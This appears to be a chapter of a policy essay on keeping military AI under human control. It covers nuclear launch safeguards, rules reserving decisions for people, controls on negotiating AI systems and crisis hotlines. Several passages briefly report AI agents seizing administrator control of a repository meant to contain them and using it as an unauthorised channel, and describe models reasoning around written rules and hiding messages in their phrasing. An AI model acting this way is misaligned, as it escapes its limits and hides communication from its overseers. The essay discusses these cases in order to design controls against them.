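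Despite these votes, several nuclear states have said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. India told the UN in October 2026 that the decision "should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). France and Britain have promised human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, and the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 used almost the same words. "Informing" is the most useful word in these promises because it covers the advice a leader receives. But a state could easily meet this requirement on paper by having an analyst glance at an AI system's summary before passing it on.

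At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear states boycotted the conference.

### Promises about everything else

Rules for decisions short of nuclear use are vaguer. Mishra and colleagues found in late 2025 that no global agreement regulated military AI and that states had only overlapping, non-binding frameworks.

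The main US rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose January 2023 version was still in force in 2026. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the military fields them, but the deputy defence secretary can waive those reviews for urgent military need. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, and because it is internal policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it.

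A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has tried to build wider agreement. At the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and calls for clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it, although the United States, which has the most military AI in known use, had endorsed the previous summit's document in 2024.

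The most ambitious promise came in November 2026. After Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go far beyond nuclear use, but the detail comes from Bessent's television interview. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major.

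Suppose A and B had both adopted every one of these rules before the night of the cut cable. Most of what their systems do would still be unregulated:

| Event | Rules that would require a human decision |
|---|---|
| A state uses a nuclear weapon | The Biden–Xi statement, the US act and the UN resolution |
| An autonomous boat fires a warning shot | Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" judgement, perhaps exercised long before the shot |
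| System A counterattacks B's computer networks | Perhaps the Trump–Xi agreement, if the attack counts as major |
| State A raises its navy's alert level | None clearly |
| System A advises the minister to raise it | None |
| System A offers System B a pause in surveillance flights | None |

Most of the danger described so far would begin with the decisions in the last three rows. States probably find it easier to reserve a nuclear launch for people because it is a single, recognisable act, while an alert or an offer can build up from many small steps.

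### Two people, a lock and two kinds of proof

Nuclear forces have needed to stop unauthorised action for decades, and their methods are more concrete than any of the declarations. An American launch order for land-based missiles goes roughly as follows:

1. The president contacts a military command centre. An officer there reads out a challenge code, and the president answers with the matching code from a card. This proves who is giving the order.
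2. The command centre sends a coded message to the launch crews. In each underground control centre, two officers decode it and compare it with sealed codes from a safe that neither can open alone. This proves that the order is genuine.
3. The order includes a code that unlocks the missiles. The crew does not have that code beforehand.
4. The two officers turn their keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to reach. Normally a second crew in another control centre must do the same before any missile launches.

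Steps 2 and 4 apply the two-person rule, under which nobody may handle a nuclear weapon or carry out a launch order alone. Each person must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

The lock in step 3 works like a permissive action link, a device built into a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming without the right code. President Kennedy ordered these links for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops had physical custody of some of them. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A lock is useful only if the people it restrains don't know the code. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, claimed that the Air Force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until the 1970s so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force disputed this.

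All of these safeguards control how an order is carried out. The president can give an order without anyone's agreement, and an authenticated order can still be based on a false alarm. A government that used these designs for System A would therefore have to extend them to cover the evidence behind an order.

The two-person rule is the easiest to extend. If two officers each miss a dangerous flaw in a proposal 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. But if both read the same summary from System A and it omits the flaw, the second officer doesn't improve the chance of catching it. The rule would work much better if one officer read the summary and the other read the raw radar tracks and System B's original message.

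A lock for System A should be separate hardware, with a code that the system cannot read. State A could put one on its ships' missile-guidance radars, so that System A could recommend switching on a radar but could not switch it on itself. An instruction to ask permission first is much weaker, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of a repository that was supposed to contain them.

Proof of who sent a message would also have to stay separate from proof that the minister approved it, because a message may really come from System A without reflecting any decision of hers. If her approval requires a code that only she holds, System B can tell a suggestion from a commitment, though the code can't show that she understood what she approved.

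### Five questions about any reserved decision

A rule that says "a human must decide" protects formal authority. Whether it also protects effective authority depends on the answers to five questions:

1. Who decides? The rule should name an office and a deputy. "A human" could be whichever junior officer is nearest.
2. With what information? The person needs some evidence that the system did not select or summarise.
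3. In how much time? The minimum should be long enough to read that evidence and ask about it.
4. With what independent advice? At least one adviser should have worked from different sources and have no stake in the system's success.
5. What happens if nobody answers? The rule should fix this before the crisis, because otherwise whoever sets the software's timer decides.

The joint proposal that reaches State A's minister at four in the morning passes only the first. She could have a much better arrangement without any new technology:

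| | The joint proposal at 4 a.m. | A rule that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The minister | The minister, or a named deputy with the same briefing |
| Information | A summary by System A | The summary, B's original message and the radar tracks |
| Time | Ten minutes | At least an hour unless someone is shooting |
| Independent advice | None | A naval officer and a diplomat who have not seen System A's recommendation |
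| No answer | Unclear | The proposal lapses and ships hold their positions |

The decision can wait an hour because ships move slowly and the cable is already broken. Asking the officer and the diplomat for their views before they see the recommendation would also limit automation bias. If they reach the same conclusion as System A, their agreement is some evidence that the conclusion is right.

The fifth question is the hardest. If silence meant acceptance, B would have a reason to send its most demanding proposals in the middle of the night, and if it meant refusal, the minister could offend B just by being asleep. A published rule that unanswered proposals lapse after an hour mostly avoids both problems, because B then learns little from silence. But letting a proposal lapse isn't safe if two ships are about to collide. State A would need a separate default for that, such as letting captains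 steer clear of each other while forbidding them to switch on missile guidance.

Nuclear states have had to settle who decides whether to retaliate if an attack destroys the government. Each new British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines what to do in that case. The prime minister makes this decision in advance, without knowing anything about the actual crisis. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could detect nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership. According to most accounts, it then gave a small crew in a deep bunker the means to order a launch, so the final choice stayed with people who had little information and nobody to ask.

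The list of reserved decisions must also be short, because a team that can properly review six proposals an hour can't control 40. State A might reserve four kinds of act: opening fire, raising the alert level, attacking a network, and offering State B anything outside the written mandate. System A could handle ordinary course changes by itself, within limits that officers set beforehand. Someone would have to check that the system wasn't splitting a reserved decision into small pieces, for instance by moving one ship at a time until the navy was in effect on alert.

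These five questions come from the failures of information, time and refusal described earlier. Nobody has measured whether a command that answers them well makes better decisions. A navy could test this in exercises by planting bad proposals and counting how many its officers approve.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells an AI system to a government may also reserve some decisions. In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disputed which of them should have final authority.

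In November 2024, Anthropic began supplying its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies through a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business, as Erskine and Miller describe. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved, and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI can infer from scattered personal data. It accepted that the military, not a private company, makes military decisions, and it did not object to partly autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic feared. It argued that existing laws and policies covered them and that a contractor should not be able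 to veto a lawful operation.

The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about what the company would allow in an emergency. A defence official told the Washington Post that the Pentagon had asked whether Claude could help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official, Anthropic's chief executive said the Pentagon could call and work it out. Anthropic called this account false and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

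On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to phase them out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses against firms tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. Neither ruling decided who should set limits on military AI.

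Both sides had a reasonable argument. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a military can't plan operations that depend on a supplier who might object partway through. But the developer may know better than its customer where a model fails, and a limit to "lawful" uses is weak where no law covers the use. The Pentagon can also change Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by itself.

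The dispute also shows how little protection a company's limits provide. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and letting AI direct autonomous weapons independently, and tied these limits to the laws and policies in force at the time. Whether or not those terms are as strong as Anthropic's, the Pentagon could change supplier within a day. Companies also change their own rules. Erskine and Miller report that OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and that in February 2025 Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

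Anthropic's two exceptions cover surveillance programmes and autonomous weapons, so neither would have helped State A's minister, whose system summarised evidence, ranked proposals and negotiated with System B. Only State A's own law could reserve security decisions for her, and a legislature could pass such a law before knowing which company would supply the system.

### Can people afford to take their time?

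The main objection to these rules is that a state that waits for a person to decide will lose to one that doesn't. The US military talks about AI largely in terms of speed. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control*, Goldstein quotes the head of US Central Command saying that AI can reduce work that took "hours and sometimes even days" to seconds. If B's system can act on a warning in seconds and A's minister needs an hour, B seems to have a large advantage.

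An hour's delay matters more if State B could destroy more in that time. If State A can absorb the first blow and still do serious damage in return, B gains little from being faster, and A can take the hour. This is why nuclear states put missiles on submarines. Britain has kept at least one of its nuclear-armed submarines at sea at all times since 1969. An attack on the country would probably not reach that submarine, so a British leader would not have to launch on a warning that might be false. Land-based missiles create pressure to decide quickly. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and a president who wanted to launch the land-based force before it was hit might have ten minutes or less to decide.

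In Schelling's model of surprise attack, with his original payoffs, waiting is better than attacking as long as *q*, the chance that the other side will attack, is below 50%. Suppose one side protects its forces so well that its loss from a surprise attack falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Its expected payoff is then 1 − 1.1*q* from waiting and 0.5 − 0.5*q* from attacking, so waiting is better until *q* reaches about 83%. A government that is 70% sure an attack is coming would strike first in the original game but wait in the second.

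Although the payoffs are invented, the direction of the effect is real. Forces that can survive an attack give people time to decide how to respond. State A could get the same effect with ordinary ships. If it keeps only three frigates near the cable, one salvo could destroy its whole local force, and its officers will want System A to shoot first. If it also keeps most of its fleet dispersed and out of range, it could lose all three frigates and still respond the next day. The government has to choose between these deployments long before the cable is cut.

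Some decisions must still be made faster than any person can make them. A missile that flies at twice the speed of sound covers 20 miles in under a minute, and a captain who waits for the minister's approval could lose the ship. Directive 3000.09 exempts some defences against such attacks from senior review, provided that a human supervises them and they don't select people as targets. A similar rule for State A could let System A shoot down the incoming missile to save the crew, but not fire at the ship that launched it, because that decision can wait for a person. For cyber defence, the rule could let software disconnect State A's own computers but not attack anyone else's.

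The reply is weakest once a war has begun. An army that finds and hits targets faster than its enemy can win battles even if both sides' forces could survive a first strike, so each commander will want fewer human checks than the other. AI could still give people more time. If System A does six hours of analysis in a minute, State A could use an hour of the time saved for human review and still act almost five hours sooner than before. That helps only if State B doesn't use the time it saves to act immediately.

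Nuclear forces may not stay survivable either, because better sensors, with AI to interpret them, might one day make submarines much easier to find. Countries with a few missiles in known locations already have less time to decide than Britain does. A state that lost confidence in its hidden forces would be tempted to delegate launch decisions again, and its rivals could make that less likely by limiting their efforts to find those forces.

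## Controls on contact between systems, and direct lines between governments

Having time to decide won't help State A's minister much if her system has already made State B an offer she hasn't seen. Governments can limit what their systems say to each other and keep a direct line open between human officials for when those limits fail.

Reid and colleagues leave out failures that occur because a human principal breaks the agreed rules. Between rival navies, this may be the most likely kind of failure, so State A should start with the controls that it can apply alone and that work whether or not State B keeps its word.

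### What one government can do alone

State A can give System A a written mandate. For the cable, the mandate might allow a withdrawal of 5 to 12 miles for up to 48 hours and require System A to refer every other subject to an officer. This addresses the risk that the system will assume it may do anything its instructions don't mention. In tests, language models have reasoned their way around written rules, so a small separate program should check each outgoing message and hold back any that breaks the limits.

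A rival can still work out the limits. If State A's maximum withdrawal is a whole number of miles from 1 to 16, and System A truthfully accepts or rejects each offer, System B can find the maximum with four offers by halving the range each time. State A could make this harder by capping the number of offers its system will answer in an hour.

Human diplomats can agree on a text *ad referendum*, which means that it has no force until their governments approve it. State A could announce in peacetime that the same rule applies to everything System A sends. Otherwise, State B might move its ships because of a plan that State A's minister later rejects.

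She would still be under pressure to accept a plan that B has accepted. A neutral program could collect both governments' answers in secret and announce only whether there was a deal, but if B had accepted and no deal was announced, B could infer that A had refused. The program could hide refusals by cancelling some accepted deals at random. With the figures used earlier for how B reads a refusal, it would have to cancel more than half of the accepted deals for B to stay confident enough to stand down, which would lose far too many good deals.

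For a second opinion, State A needs a model from a different developer, with different data and no access to the link. A model that reads System B's messages can be misled by the same false message as System A. State A can test its two models on old incidents and count how often both get the same incident wrong, but it can't include System B in this test. The two governments could exchange lists of the test cases their systems got wrong, but such a list would also show a rival how to fool the system.

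Finally, State A can make every delegation expire. System A's permission to move ships could be a digital certificate with an end time, after which the ships' computers reject its orders unless the certificate is renewed. Emergencies declared under American law also end unless renewed, but presidents have kept renewing the Iran emergency, so State A should cap the number of renewals. But if the certificate expires during a close manoeuvre, officers who haven't been following events suddenly have several ships to direct. An overlap in which they take over gradually would help. B could also plan around the expiry time if it knew it.

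### What both governments have to agree on

Verifying the sender's identity protects State A from a third party that sends messages in System B's name. The two governments would exchange public keys in person long before a crisis. System B would sign each message with its secret key, and System A would check the signature with the matching public key. Each message would also carry a number and a time, so that System A could detect when someone had recorded an old message, such as "we are withdrawing", and sent it again.

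A valid signature proves only that someone with B's key sent the message. It would still be valid if B had replaced the model an hour earlier. Some chips can produce a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. A could use it to detect a change, but would have to trust the chip's maker and still wouldn't know how the new version behaves. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies have yet to fill.

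A and B would also have to agree on a single logged channel, with messages in a language that officers on both sides can read. The network itself should block every other route, because agents may find their own, as OpenAI's did when they turned a software repository into a message board without permission. Each log entry can include a short code computed from the previous entry, which makes the log hard to falsify. Anyone who alters an old message must also alter every later code, and the altered log will no longer match the rival's copy.

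Readable text can still hide a message. If System B can phrase each message in eight equally natural ways, its choice of phrasing can carry three bits of information. A hundred messages can then carry 300 bits, enough for about 60 letters. Reid and colleagues examine hidden signals of this kind among other failures, including communication between agents that gradually becomes impossible for people to follow. Fixed forms with a few fields would remove most of the room for hidden text. They would also remove much of the reason to use a language model as a negotiator, because it could not propose a compromise that the form's designers had not foreseen.

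Someone also has to read the log. Reading a hundred messages of 150 words takes about an hour at 250 words a minute, and two systems could send thousands more in that time. A limit of one message a minute would let an officer keep up, but the link would lose much of the speed that made it attractive.

### Borrowing a circuit breaker from the stock market

A circuit breaker halts automated activity when it crosses a threshold fixed in advance. American exchanges use the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, and compare it with the previous day's close:

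| Fall in the index | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day, whatever the time |

Regulators adopted these thresholds after the flash crash of 2010, when the market fell about 9% and the older circuit breaker, which required a 10% fall, did not trigger. The 7% threshold halted trading on four days in March 2020.

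China had a worse experience with the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016. The rule halted trading for 15 minutes when the index fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators suspended it. One common explanation is that traders sold faster as the index neared the threshold because they feared being unable to sell later. A navy that expects a freeze might likewise rush its ships into position before it starts.

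An exchange also has one index that everyone can see, while A and B have their own sensors. Suppose they agree to halt after three threatening moves within ten minutes, and each system independently detects 90% of such moves. After three such moves, there is a 40% chance that exactly one system has detected all three. That system would stop while the other carried on, which could be more dangerous than having no breaker. If either system's count were enough to stop both, the chance that both stop would rise from 53% to 93%. False alarms would also become more common, and B could claim to have counted three moves whenever a pause suited it.

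The two governments would also need the same definition of "halt". A ship can't simply stop in a strong current, and no captain will switch off his defences because a program has paused. One possible definition is:

| Activity | During a halt |
|---|---|
| Messages between the systems | Stop, apart from a signed notice of the halt |
| Advice to each system's own officers | Continues |
| Ship movements | Officers give all orders, and ships keep two miles apart |
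| Missile-guidance radars | Stay off unless a missile is in the air |
| Calls between officers | Continue |
| Restart | Needs a code from an officer on each side |

Even a clear definition can favour one side. If B has four ships beside the cable and A has one, a freeze preserves B's advantage, and B has no reason to hurry to enter its code. A time limit on the halt would help A, but it would also let the systems restart before anyone understood what had gone wrong.

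### When people call each other

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The next year, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a direct hotline between Washington and Moscow. It began as a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Text gave leaders time to think and made mistranslation less likely. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour.

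In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the aircraft for the start of an American intervention. An officer in State A could send a similar warning to explain a frigate's movements before the rival has to guess their purpose.

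The early hotline also depended on a cable across Europe, which a bulldozer in Denmark and a farmer's plough in Finland each cut by accident. A radio link served as a backup. States A and B would also need a backup, and their main line should not cross the same seabed as the cable in dispute.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 worked at a lower level, between the American and Soviet navies. They agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, to signal their intentions when manoeuvring close together and to meet every year to review complaints. The agreement set no minimum distance between ships. Dangerous encounters became less common afterwards, though better relations between the two countries were probably part of the reason. The agreement didn't prevent deliberate confrontation, and in 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The yearly meeting may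 be the most useful part for A and B to copy, because their officers could compare logs and argue about false alarms outside a crisis.

Routine use also keeps a line working. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which are staffed around the clock and exchange notices such as warnings of missile tests. Under the New START arms treaty alone, the United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation. In 2016 the Obama administration used the centres' link to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. The operators knew the equipment and each other's procedures because they used them every day.

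Better equipment for direct lines won't help if a rival government chooses not to answer. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador in Beijing spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. North Korea stopped answering South Korea's daily calls two months later. Some Chinese officials reportedly compare a hotline to a seat belt for a speeding driver, because they think it would encourage American forces to take more risks near China.

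Better equipment could help when both leaders want to talk and can't. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, has proposed CATALINK, a crisis communication system for the leaders of all nuclear states. Its simple devices would send short messages over a network that could switch routes and radio frequencies if war or a cyber attack disabled the usual ones. The designs would be public, so each government could look for hidden weaknesses. CATALINK could connect more than two capitals, which would matter to A and B if a third state had cut the cable. Leaders would still have to decide whether to believe the messages they received, however secure the system was. No nuclear state is publicly known to have adopted it.

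### The US–China incident channel

The newest direct line between rival governments is for accidents involving AI. On 24 September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks. The next day, while Xi Jinping was in Washington, the two countries agreed to set up an incident channel and continue the dialogue.

The two governments describe the agreement slightly differently. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The Chinese business outlet Caixin describes a channel for AI-related incidents and a China-US AI dialogue about risks and benefits, with the next session in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports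 that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter more than the AI channel in a dispute like the one between A and B.

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes remarks that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also said that they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but the agreement alone doesn't show that the channel was already usable.

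Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The next day, Bessent described the understanding about human involvement in military decisions, but it appears in no written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

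Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed the dialogue's own session for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an outcome, and there is no clear public confirmation that the session took place. If it did, it may have settled some of the channel's details in private.

Three important parts are missing from what has been made public. One is a threshold for "serious" incidents, a term Bessent uses but nobody has defined. A rule based only on damage would miss some of the most dangerous cases. If a company's agents broke into a rival country's naval network and changed nothing, the damage would be small, but that country might think a government had begun an attack. The threshold should include anything the other side could mistake for a hostile act by the state.

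Public statements also don't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who led the first dialogue according to the United Daily News, both handle economic policy, but an alert at any hour has to reach someone who can hold back a military response. Because the dialogue is linked to trade talks, a government could also suspend it over a trade dispute, and the channel with it, unless the two sides keep the channel separate from the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

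The third missing part is a duty on companies to report incidents to whoever runs the channel, because a government can't warn a rival about an incident it doesn't know about. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a state office, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days would be too slow for most naval standoffs. Even a 24-hour deadline would have done little in July, because OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended. To be useful, the duty would have to cover unexplained activity as well as confirmed incidents, and the receiving office would have to handle many false alarms. In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Those requirements could include proving that they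 can detect unexplained activity.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or widen a war. The case of the cut cable can serve as one such scenario.

### The cable dispute, hour by hour

Suppose A and B have adopted every control described above, along with the locks and reserved decisions from the previous section.

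At 1 a.m. the cable goes dead. State A's duty officer calls her counterpart in State B before either system sends a message. He answers, and they open the link. System A receives a certificate to coordinate ship movements within its mandate for 48 hours. If he hadn't answered, she would have had to choose between keeping the link closed while ships gathered and opening it, relying on System B for everything she learned about its government. State A's rules should settle that choice beforehand, and keeping the link closed unless a human answers is probably safer.

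By 2 a.m. the systems have exchanged 60 messages, and an officer on each side has read them all. B's signed ship tracks show nothing near the break. State A's second model, which uses A's own sonar, finds nothing there either. That result is reassuring only if the sonar could have detected a submarine there, so the second model's report should include an assessment of whether it could.

At 2:20 one of B's patrol boats turns sharply to avoid a fishing boat. System A recommends switching on a missile-guidance radar, but the hardware lock prevents it from doing so itself. System A counts the turn as the third threatening move in ten minutes. System B counts only two because its records show a routine turn. The agreed rule halts both systems when either one counts three, so both halt. The officers talk, and A learns about the fishing boat. The remaining danger is that A's nearest captain sees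 a warship coming toward him and has heard none of the conversation. Halting the software can't stop him from firing in what he believes is self-defence.

The link reopens at 3 a.m., after both officers enter their codes. System B proposes a withdrawal of twenty miles in return for a pause in System A's surveillance flights. The program that checks System A's messages blocks A's reply, and an officer answers instead that the flights are not under discussion. The delay may still give B information, since this answer took fifteen minutes and the earlier ones took one.

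At 4 a.m. the systems finish a joint proposal for both navies to withdraw ten miles. The minister has an hour, the original evidence and two independent advisers. One of them, a diplomat, notices that B's divers would reach the break first and could remove evidence. The minister calls her counterpart in B and asks for a joint inspection. He could refuse the call or take her request as a sign of bad faith. Her advisers may also have missed something that the proposal left out, although they had other sources to check.

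B agrees at 5 a.m., and both ministers enter their approval codes. The navies withdraw one mile at a time and confirm each step. Each step takes ten minutes, so they finish at 6:40. The repair ship arrives after sunrise.

The certificate expires at 1 a.m. two days later, with six hours of repairs left. A named officer renews it once and gives her reasons in writing. If the dispute lasted for months, the minister could raise the cap on renewals, and each extension would probably receive less attention than the last.

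State A could still lose even if everything went as planned that night. B's government might have cut the cable itself to draw A's ships ten miles away, and told neither its duty officer nor System B. Both would then answer every question honestly. The signatures would be valid, the log would be complete, and A's minister would have had enough time and good advice. The joint inspection might expose the sabotage, unless B's divers had already tampered with the evidence.
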